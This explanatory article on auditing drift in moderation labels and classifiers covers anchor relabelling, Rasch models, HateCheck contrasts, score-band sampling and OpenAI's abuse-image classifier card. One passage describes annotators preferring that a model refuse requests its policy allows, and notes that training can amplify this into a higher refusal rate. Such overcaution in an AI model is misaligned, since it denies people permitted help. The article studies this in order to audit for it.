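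The test can give a wrong answer if the auditor chooses anchors by their old labels. Suppose a platform has 1,000 borderline comments, and on any reading an annotator has a 30 percent chance of marking each one as a threat. The auditor picks 250 that annotators marked positive and 250 that they marked negative. On the second reading, annotators mark 30 percent of each group as positive, so 75 old negatives become positive and 175 old positives become negative. McNemar's statistic is 100²/250, or 40, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the standard has narrowed, even though it hasn't moved.

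Exam boards face the same problem when they check whether markers have become stricter. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) stud­ies how the choice of exam papers for re-marking affects the results. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the same marking behaviour can look stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending on which exam papers the researchers select.

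Drawing anchors at random avoids this, but a random sample may contain very few threats. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend another method, which requires two people to have scored the same items in the first period. To apply it to comments, the auditor takes those that the first annotator marked negative and finds the share that a second annotator marked positive at the time. If that share was 30 percent and current annotators also mark 30 percent of those comments positive, the standard probably hasn't moved. In the researchers' simulations, such comparisons detected real drift well and rarely raised false alarms.

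The conditions of the second reading should also match those of the first. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), people sorted images into categories with an average accuracy of 94.9 percent, but for 18 annotators accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. An auditor who puts all the anchors at the end of a shift could mistake tiredness for a new policy. The mix of comments in the queue matters too, because annotators may widen a category when it becomes rare. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* kept some older papers in its second batch partly for this reason.

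Regular checks can catch a shift early. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends relabelling a small fixed set at the start of every batch. It also warns that agreement averaged over a whole project can be high even when the last batches are poor, so the auditor should examine each batch separately.

When a language model does the labelling, the organisation should have it relabel the anchors after every change to the model or its settings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a frozen set with a version number and a digital fingerprint, so that any edit to the file can be detected. In its example, the model's agreement with human labels starts at a kappa of 0.61. It falls to 0.58 after a model update, which passes, and to 0.53 after another change, which triggers a warning. Kappa can fall whether the model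 has widened or narrowed the category, so an auditor also needs to count the labels that changed in each direction.

### Split the rise between the comments and the standard

The platform's flag rate, the share of comments that annotators mark as threats, rose by 3.4 percentage points. Part of the rise may have come from a change in what people were posting about. To find out, the auditor needs records of all the comments annotators read, including those they didn't flag, sorted by topic.

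| | Share of comments last year | Flag rate last year | Share of comments this year | Flag rate this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport and politics | 20% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Everything else | 80% | 1% | 70% | 2% |
| All comments | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 6.2% |

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a change. To find the part due to the mix of comments, the auditor multiplies each group's change in share by its average flag rate over the two years. Sport and politics gained 10 points of share at an average flag rate of 13 percent, which adds 1.3 points. Everything else lost 10 points of share at an average flag rate of 1.5 percent, which subtracts 0.15 points. The changed mix accounts for 1.15 points.

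To find how much of the rise is due to flagging within groups, the auditor multiplies each group's change in flag rate by its average share. This gives 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 points for sport and politics, and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 points for everything else, or 2.25 points in total. The two parts of the rise add up to 3.4 points, so about two-thirds of it happened within groups.

A lower bar for flagging would explain the rise within each group, but so would nastier comments. To tell which happened, the auditor can ask current annotators to relabel a random sample of last year's comments. Applying this year's flag rates to last year's mix gives 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 2, or 4.8 percent. If the annotators flag about that share, the standard has moved enough to explain the rise within groups. If they flag 2.8 percent, as last year's annotators did, the comments have changed instead.

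Annotators shouldn't decide which group a comment belongs to. If they sorted comments into "heated" and "calm", for instance, and began to call milder comments heated, some of the change in their standard would look like a change in the mix of comments. Grouping comments by the forum where they appeared is safer.

### Estimate each annotator's severity

The bar could have fallen because every annotator lowered it, or because the platform hired people who flag more readily. A many-facet Rasch model can help distinguish the two. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the form

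log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ − α,

where *p* is the chance that an annotator answers yes. The comment's position on the scale is θ, the difficulty of the question is δ, and the annotator's "severity" is α. A high δ means that only extreme comments get a yes, and a high α means that the annotator seldom says yes. If θ and δ are equal, an annotator with α = 0 says yes 50 percent of the time, one with α = 1 does so 27 percent of the time, and one with α = −1 does so 73 percent of the time.

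The model can separate a lenient annotator from one who happened to get mild comments only if annotators' work overlaps. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) planned for this overlap when they built a hate-speech scale from 50,000 comments. Each worker rated 20 new comments and 6 reference comments that ranged from supportive speech to calls for genocide, and four people rated each new comment. This linked all the workers in a single network, so the researchers could compare two people who had no new comments in common.

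They asked ten questions about matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence, instead of relying on one verdict. Most of the questions had graded answers, for which the model has an extra term for the difficulty of each step up the scale. The question about genocide had the highest difficulty, at 3.11, and the one about general sentiment had the lowest, at −2.62. The estimates of workers' severity had a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, which means that the model could distinguish strict workers from lenient ones with little error, not that the workers agreed with one another.

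Kennedy and colleagues kept 7,619 of 11,143 workers. They dropped those who answered erratically or missed obvious references to social groups, and also some whose estimated severity was extreme. Dropping the extreme workers is reasonable when building a scale, but an auditor should keep them, because they may be the people who responded most strongly to a new penalty.

An auditor looking for change over time also has to keep the scale fixed. The model measures annotators relative to one another, so if they all lower their thresholds equally, the result can look the same as if the comments had become worse. To prevent this, the auditor gives the anchor comments the same θ in both years and estimates each annotator's α separately for each year. If the average α of the annotators who worked in both years has fallen from 0 to −0.5, they now say yes to a comment in the middle of the scale 62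 percent of the time instead of 50. If their α hasn't changed but the new staff average −1, hiring explains the shift.

The method takes annotators' time. In this study, almost a quarter of the ratings were of reference comments. An organisation that already has several people label some of the same comments can get part of the benefit without extra annotation.

### Ask people outside the organisation

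The checks so far can show that the annotators' boundary has moved, but not whether it moved towards the written definition or away from it. To find that out, the auditor needs the comments relabelled by people who have no stake in the result. They shouldn't lose work for finding too many or too few threats, and they shouldn't see the original labels or the dates of the comments.

Suppose the platform's annotators read 10,000 comments each year and marked 280 as threats last year and 620 this year. Outsiders read 200 of each year's positives and compare them with the written definition. They confirm 85 percent of last year's sample and 65 percent of this year's, which implies about 238 and 403 real threats. Of the 340 additional positives, about 165 are threats under the definition and 175 aren't. The platform is catching more threats and has also widened the label. With a sample of this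 size, this year's estimate of 403 is uncertain by about 40 comments.

The outsiders should also read a sample of comments that annotators left unmarked. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the platform now misses fewer threats or people are posting more of them.

Outsiders can also mislabel comments, especially if they don't know a forum's slang or can't see the rest of the conversation. At least two outsiders should label each comment separately. If they disagree with each other as often as with the platform's staff, the written definition is probably too vague to settle these cases. Kennedy and colleagues point out that several raters can agree on a biased judgement, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

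Appeals and court cases provide a second opinion that the organisation doesn't have to commission. But people contest only some decisions, and a court may dismiss a fraud case for weak evidence even if the person committed fraud. Michigan's review of its unemployment cases was more informative because it covered people who had not appealed, and it reversed about 70 percent of the findings. An auditor can similarly send a random sample of uncontested decisions through the appeals process.

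### Match the shift to an incentive

Before looking at the labels, the auditor should list new laws, staff targets and scandals that could have moved the standard. Once they know roughly when it moved, they can compare that date with the list. A large platform may face a new law or scandal every month, so whenever the shift happened, something on the list will have come shortly before it. The auditor also needs to know when managers told annotators about a change, because a company may prepare for a law months before it takes effect.

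If the incentive affected every team, label categories it didn't apply to can serve as the comparison group. Suppose a law introduces fines for missed threats but not for missed spam, and the same annotators label both. If the share of anchors they mark positive rises by 6 points for threats and 1 point for spam, the law could explain about 5 points of the rise for threats.

Insults would be a poor comparison. If the fines lead annotators to label insults as threats, the insult category shrinks as the threat category grows, and the difference between them exaggerates the effect. Spam would be a better comparison because annotators are unlikely to confuse it with threats.

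### Repair the labels

An organisation can make widening less likely by recording a comment's severity separately from the decision about what to do with it. An annotator might rate severity from 1 to 5, and a rule would determine which ratings lead to removal. If a new fine makes managers more cautious, they can change the rule and leave the ratings alone. Kennedy and colleagues make a similar case for continuous scales, which allow several thresholds with a different response at each. They also found that the share of raters who call a comment hate speech is a poor substitute for a severity score, since it explained only 36 percent of the variation in their scale. Ratings can drift too, so the organisation still needs anchors.

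Annotators should also be able to say that they don't know. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* gave its annotators an "unsure" label and a separate one for garbled text. Developers can leave such cases out of the training data or give them less weight. But annotators who fear blame may start using "unsure" for every hard case, so someone should track how often each person chooses it and send a sample of those cases for a second reading.

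Quality checks should penalise false alarms as well as misses. In a test of mostly threats, an annotator who marks everything as a threat can outscore a careful one. If the test has 25 threats and 25 harmless comments, the first annotator scores 50 percent, while one who recognises every harmless comment and 80 percent of the threats scores 90. The organisation may have good reason to consider a miss much worse than a false alarm, but it can reflect that in the rule for acting on a label, where other people can see and question it.

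Finally, the organisation should store each label with the date, the annotator and the version of the definition that applied. When the definition changes, annotators can label the anchors under both versions so that engineers can estimate how many old labels to revise. A team that later uses the data for another purpose can also see which definition each label follows.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

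The European Union will legally require some of this record-keeping. The AI Act's data-governance rules, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes decisions about public benefits and some police assessments of whether a person will reoffend, but not ordinary content moderation.

Developers of these systems must have suitable practices for annotation and labelling, and must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A city that trained a model on a "yes fraud" label would presumably have to state whether the label meant deliberate fraud or any breach of the rules. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future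 inputs, for example when a model's flags determine which cases staff check next.

The article requires data to be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, and developers must keep them as complete and accurate as they can. It includes no test for deciding what counts as an error. A company could argue that labels are correct if they follow its current guidelines, however broad those have become. The reference to intended purpose supports a stricter reading, in which a label that also covers honest mistakes is an error in a system meant to find fraud. The article doesn't mention anchor items or independent relabelling. For high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, such as those that follow rules written by programmers, its requirements apply only to test data.

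These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Developers who follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

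The amended Act also lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Subject to strict safeguards, an auditor could use this exception to check whether a widened fraud label is applied disproportionately to one ethnic group.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a benefits agency could keep using an existing model until then without meeting the Act's requirements for its training labels.

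## How to find out what concept a model learned

An audit of the labels shows what annotators counted as positive, but the model may have learned a different concept. People outside the organisation often can't see the labels, though they can still test the model. How much they learn depends on their access. Some auditors can only submit comments and see which ones are flagged, while others have the model's scores, its training data or a full copy of the model.

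### Change one feature at a time

An auditor who can only send comments to a model can send two that differ in one respect and see whether its output changes. If the model flags "We're going to murder you on Saturday" both with and without "5–0" at the end, it is probably not using the score as evidence that the writer means football.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a large set of such contrasts for hate speech, which the researchers define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one. From earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate, they listed 59 things a detector should get right and kept 29 as tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five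 trained annotators checked every sentence. The researchers dropped sentences if fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same templates, which left 3,728.

They ran the tests on two models based on Google's BERT language model and on two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences each one flagged as hateful.

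| Kind of sentence | Hateful? | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Yes | 87% | 76% | 100% | 5% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Yes | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | No | 61% | 67% | 72% | 82% |
| Statement that no member of a group deserves to die, and similar | No | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
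| Neutral mention of a group | No | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Criticism of hate that quotes it | No | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Harmless swearing | No | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The pattern across a column is better evidence of a model's concept than any single figure. The first BERT model flagged neutral sentences such as "I live with two immigrants" almost as often as threats, so it seems to have learned that mentioning certain groups is itself a sign of hate. Perspective accepted most neutral mentions of groups but flagged nearly every sentence that put a group near a violent or insulting phrase, even when the writer was objecting to the phrase. None of the four models confused ordinary swearing with hate.

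SiftNinja's results show why an auditor needs to test both harmful and harmless sentences. SiftNinja did very well on most of the harmless sentences, but only because it flagged so little, and it missed 95 percent of the direct threats. It also flagged reclaimed slurs more often than hateful ones. The systems tested date from 2020, so these figures illustrate the method better than they describe today's filters.

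Failing a paired test reveals a specific fault in a model, but a model that passes may still have faults that nobody wrote a test for. Röttger and colleagues also left out subjects on which people disagree, such as hateful humour, because they wanted every sentence to have a clear label. Widening mostly happens among disputed cases, so an auditor looking for it has to write further pairs around the organisation's own definition.

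Developers can also train on sentences like those in the test. To produce hateful and safe examples for a moderation model, OpenAI filled sentence templates with a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. This is a sensible fix for the first BERT model's fault, but a model trained this way may do well on short template sentences and still misread a long argument between real people.

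*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck's contrasts to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Auditors working in those languages need local speakers to think of harmless sentences that a filter is likely to misclassify. Over-refusal benchmarks similarly test chatbots on harmless prompts that they are likely to refuse.

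### Find the point where the model flags half

Paired examples show which features affect a model's output, but not how severe a comment has to be before the model flags it. To find that threshold, an auditor can write a graded series of comments. In an invented example, people who know the written definition of a threat rate several hundred comments from 1 (grumbling) to 10 (a detailed plan to kill someone), and comments rated 6 or higher meet the definition. The auditor then runs them all through the model.

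| Severity of comment | Flagged by last year's model | Flagged by this year's model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 12% | 41% |
| 5 | 31% | 68% |
| 6 | 58% | 88% |
| 7 | 84% | 97% |

Last year's model reached 50 percent between levels 5 and 6. Linear interpolation puts the crossing point at 5 + (50 − 31)/(58 − 31), or 5.7. This year's model crosses at 4 + (50 − 41)/(68 − 41), or 4.3, so its line is now well below the written one.

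When a classifier starts flagging more comments, the operator may have lowered the threshold from, say, 0.7 to 0.4 without retraining the model. An auditor needs the scores, not just the flags, to tell whether the threshold or the model changed, because an unchanged model gives the same comment the same score whatever the threshold.

A single series can also miss a new kind of case that annotators have started to include. If they began to count insults as threats, the auditor would need a second series that runs from mild to vicious insults without any threat. The wording should also vary within each level. If "kill" appears only in the top levels, a model that reacts to that word will appear to measure severity.

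### Relabel a sample from each score band

An auditor can use the model's scores on real comments to estimate how often a mistake happens in practice, which test sentences can't show. The auditor sorts the comments into bands by score, draws a random sample from each band, and asks outsiders to label the samples by the written definition.

| Score | Comments in band | Sample read | Threats in sample | Estimated threats in band |
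|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5,000 | 200 | 20 | 500 |
| Below 0.4 | 92,000 | 400 | 1 | 230 |

If the platform flags every comment scoring 0.7 or higher, about 1,600 of the 3,000 flagged comments are threats. Precision is therefore 1,600/3,000, or 53 percent, plus or minus about 5 points. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would give 240/400, or 60 percent, which is too high because the top band supplies half of the sample but only a third of the flags.

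Recall is much less certain. The estimate is 1,600 out of 2,330 threats, or 69 percent, but the figure of 230 threats in the lowest band is based on one comment. The true number in that band could plausibly be from about 6 to nearly 1,300, which puts recall between 47 and 76 percent. An auditor could get a better estimate by reading more comments from the lowest band.

The auditor can also use the bands to tell whether the labels or the training caused the problem. Comments scored between 0.7 and 0.9 ought to be threats about 80 percent of the time, but the outsiders marked only 40 percent as threats. The auditor can give the same 200 comments to the platform's own annotators. If they mark about 160 as threats, the model has accurately learned a wide standard. If they mark about 80, the annotators agree with the outsiders, and the model's scores are too high.

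All of this depends on who does the relabelling. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules and had a model judge each one ten times. Going by the consensus of those judgments, 685 were violations, and the safety filters caught 658 of them (96.1 percent). That figure doesn't account for mistakes that the grader and the filters share.

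The same evaluation reports a "safe output" rate of 99.1 percent, where an image is safe if the grader approved it or the filters caught it. A harmless image therefore counts as a success even when the filters block it, so a system that blocked every image would score 100 percent. The rate reasonably measures how many bad images get through, but it doesn't show whether the positive class has grown too wide.

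### Check what else the score follows

A score can have decent precision and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Social scientists ask whether a measure has *construct validity*, meaning that it captures the concept it is meant to capture. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach have argued for applying the same test to computer systems. A valid score should rise and fall with other measures of the same concept, and it should not change with qualities that the concept excludes.

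An auditor could check whether a model's threat score is higher for messages that their targets found frightening enough to report to the police. The auditor could then compare the scores of comments with and without swearing, using only comments that outsiders have judged harmless, since real threats may well contain more swearing than other comments do. If the average score is 0.55 with swearing and 0.08 without, the model treats swearing as part of a threat.

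Agreement between two scores is weak evidence if they have a common origin. Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so we would expect the two to agree even where both are wrong.

Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, studied three widely reused detectors, one each for hate, offensiveness and toxicity. They used a dataset in which five crowdworkers judged each of 3,481 comments on political news against a definition of each concept. The researchers then coded a smaller set for features such as sarcasm, insults and whom the comment addressed, and analysed 823 comments aimed at someone or something.

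The toxic, offensive and hateful labels overlapped heavily. About three-quarters of the comments that a majority called toxic were also called offensive, and only 21 of the 148 hateful comments received neither of the other labels. Insults and name-calling predicted all three labels. The definition of hate requires a target group, and comments aimed at a group or an individual were more likely to be labeled hateful, but having such a target predicted the toxic label more strongly. Sarcasm and threats also predicted the toxic label, although the definition of toxicity mentions neither.

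Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that people who reuse a model can't assume it detects the concept in its name. They advise first reading the definition and the annotation task to work out what the model is likely to flag.

The conclusion is sound, but the study supports it only indirectly. It analysed new labels from crowdworkers rather than the three models' output, and it had to borrow a definition of offensiveness for the new dataset because the original project gave its annotators none. The study also found that who labelled a comment had a larger effect than any feature of the comment. That comparison overstates the annotators' influence, because the statistic contrasts people who never use a label with people who always do.

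### Compare the score with what happened

Some organisations publish neither their model nor a way to query it, but an auditor can still obtain records of past scores and of what later happened to the people scored. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) shows how to use such records.

The auditor trains two readable models on the same people and the same features. The first, the mimic, learns to reproduce the secret model's scores, and the second learns to predict the real outcome. Both add up a separate contribution from each feature, with extra terms for pairs of features where needed, so the auditor can subtract one model from the other. If being under 25 adds 0.9 to the mimic's risk and 0.5 to the outcome model's, the secret score gives youth more weight than the outcomes justify. The auditor has to put both models on one scale before comparing them, because a score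 may not rise evenly with the outcome. For example, a Chicago police risk score had little relation to the outcome below 350 points, but above that the outcome rose sharply with the score.

Tan and colleagues first tested this on scores whose inputs were already known. One published formula for finding weapons in police stops gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic recovered those weights from 126,457 stops and gave the remaining features zero. The Chicago police had said that their score used only 8 of the 16 available features, and the mimic gave no importance to the other 8, which included race and sex.

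For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on the effect of past offences but disagreed on the effect of race. COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their later records warranted. It also overestimated the risk for women and underestimated it for men.

A gap like this has several possible causes. Only 19 percent of the people in the data were women, and 0.5 percent were over 70, so both models had little data on some groups. COMPAS may be a simpler formula that can't represent some combinations of features. It may also use facts that the auditor doesn't have. Tan and colleagues devised a test for such missing facts. If a missing fact affects the score and also helps to predict the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should make their largest errors on the same people. They found signs of this in ProPublica's data, so the data probably lack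 at least one important input to COMPAS.

The method can only show how a model differs from the outcome it is compared with. ProPublica's records cover new arrests, so the comparison can reveal where COMPAS departs from arrests but not whether arrests reflect actual crime. An auditor of a benefits model could run into the same problem. Suppose again that a label merging fraud with mistakes is positive for 12 percent of fluent speakers and 22 percent of people with weak Dutch, although both groups commit fraud equally often. A mimic of a model trained on the merged label gives weak Dutch a contribution of about 0.73 on the log-odds scale. An outcome model trained on the same label also gives it 0.73, so the auditor sees no gap. An outcome model trained only on proven fraud gives it zero, so the auditor sees a gap of 0.73.

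An auditor who has a copy of the model, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's, can test how the score responds to a feature by scoring two invented people who differ only in that feature. This doesn't require a mimic model, but the auditor still needs data on outcomes to judge whether the difference in scores is justified.

### Recover the rules behind annotators' choices

Researchers have tried to infer a definition of "harmful" from the choices used to train a reward model, which don't state one. A constitution is a list of written principles for judging answers, and *inverse constitutional AI* infers such a list from annotators' choices. A language model generates principles that would explain which answer in each pair the annotator chose, and the researchers keep those that best predict the choices. *What's in My Human Feedback?*, a 2025 method, finds candidate explanations with a sparse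 autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into many simple features, only a few of which are active at once.

Suppose the method produces the candidate concept "prefer the answer that refuses". In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, 200 pair a refusal with a real answer, and annotators chose the refusal in 140 of them, or 70 percent. That alone doesn't show widening, because refusing may have been right, so the auditor checks the 200 requests against the developer's policy. The policy forbids 100 of them and allows the other 100. Annotators preferred refusal for 80 of the forbidden requests and 60 of the allowed ones. Their preference for refusing allowed requests is worrying because training can turn even a modest preference into a much higher refusal rate.

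A rule that predicts annotators' choices may not be the reason for them. Refusals are usually short and polite, so annotators who like short, polite answers would appear to prefer refusals. The auditor can test this on pairs in which neither answer refuses. If annotators also favour the shorter answer there, brevity probably explains part of the apparent preference for refusals. The recovered rules describe only the annotators, so the auditor still has to test the finished model.

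### Look inside the model

An auditor with a full copy of the model can study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One way is to run a few hundred comments about sport and a few hundred about other things through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a concept vector, a direction that stands for "sport". The auditor then adds a little of this vector to the activations for a neutral comment. If the threat score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the model probably treats sport as a sign of a threat.

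An auditor can use a concept vector only to test an idea they already have. To find concepts they haven't thought of, they can use a sparse autoencoder, which learns thousands of features without the auditor specifying any in advance. The auditor picks out the features that most affect the threat score and reads the comments that activate each one. A feature that activates on comments about goals, referees and away fans would be a reason to suspect that the positive class includes football banter.

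Both tools can mislead. Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it affects the score, because a model may encode that a comment is in French without using that information. Adding or removing the concept's direction is a better test, but a large change can produce activations that no real comment would, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it scores real comments. The direction also depends on the examples used to find it. If most of the comments about sport are also rude, the direction will partly represent rudeness.

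The names of features are guesses too. A person or, often, another language model reads the comments that activate a feature most strongly and summarizes them in a phrase. A feature called "football" may also respond to election results, and its top examples wouldn't show that. An auditor should treat a finding from inside a model as a hypothesis and test it with paired comments, which show what the model does to people's posts.

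### OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier

Most outsiders have to rely on what a developer publishes. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse images. A model card describes a model's purpose, data and performance. Platforms use classifiers to find new images because hash matching finds only those that someone has already identified. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI's model card is the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner, so it had a stake in the release.

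Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card defines the classifier's categories, explains its intended uses, and gives basic details of the training and test data. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted material from past cases, with help from NCMEC. An organisation that adopts the classifier can therefore compare the classifier's positive class with the law that governs the organisation's reports, which it can't do with a product that gives only a score.

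OpenAI also tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, compared with its existing tool, the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, and that an image it flagged was about twice as likely to show abuse.

The two results are equivalent. If the old tool flags 1,000 images and the new one flags 520, and both find the same abusive images, precision must rise by a factor of 1,000/520, or 1.9. Neither result gives the precision itself, which could have gone from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 77. But the new tool's precision can't exceed 100 percent, so the old tool's can't have exceeded about 52 percent, and at least nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Removing so many false alarms without losing real cases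 narrows the flagged class towards the intended concept, whereas a higher threshold on the old tool would probably have missed more abuse.

Testing on uploads matters because precision depends on how rare the abuse is. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of abuse images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. On a test set that is half abuse, its precision is 99 percent. On a platform where 1 image in 1,000 shows abuse, it is about 8 percent. ROOST notes that OpenAI explains in the card why precision can differ greatly between a held-out test set and real traffic.

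Early partners reported their own results, which should not be averaged because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a ban also depends on the company's rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall.

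The detection rates in the card differ by race. The main signal detected about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups reported, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. It missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. An overall detection rate could easily hide this gap. If one abuse image in ten were tagged as showing a Black child and the signal detected 88 percent of the rest, its overall rate would still be about 85 percent.

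For these children, the model learned a narrower concept than OpenAI intended. Lowering the threshold would find more of them but raise more false alarms for everyone. Better training images might help without adding false alarms, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for this material. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look, so the tags may make the comparison less clear. Detection was also weaker for the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

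### What outsiders still can't check

Most people can't run even the simplest test. OpenAI lets only approved organisations use the classifier, and ROOST says that they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The restriction is sensible, since an open service would let offenders find out which images the classifier misses. Testing recall would also require images that are illegal to possess in most countries. A researcher can't create a pair of images that differ in one feature, as Röttger and colleagues did with sentences.

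An approved company can estimate precision on its own uploads by relabeling samples of them. It will struggle to measure recall, because almost everything with a low score is innocent, so its staff would have to look through an enormous number of private pictures to find what the classifier missed. The company also can't see the training labels. Those came from past cases, so kinds of abuse that platforms have always overlooked may be scarce in both the training and the test data, which would make the published detection rates too high.

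Outsiders also can't tell whether 61.3 percent is unusually low or typical, because other developers of such classifiers don't publish a card. The developer that disclosed a weakness may look worse than competitors that have never reported theirs, which gives those competitors a reason to stay silent.

In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of these tools. A common test would let people compare products on the same images. Its builders will have to decide which images count as abuse. If they base that decision on reports platforms have already filed, the benchmark will define abuse too widely or too narrowly wherever the platforms did.
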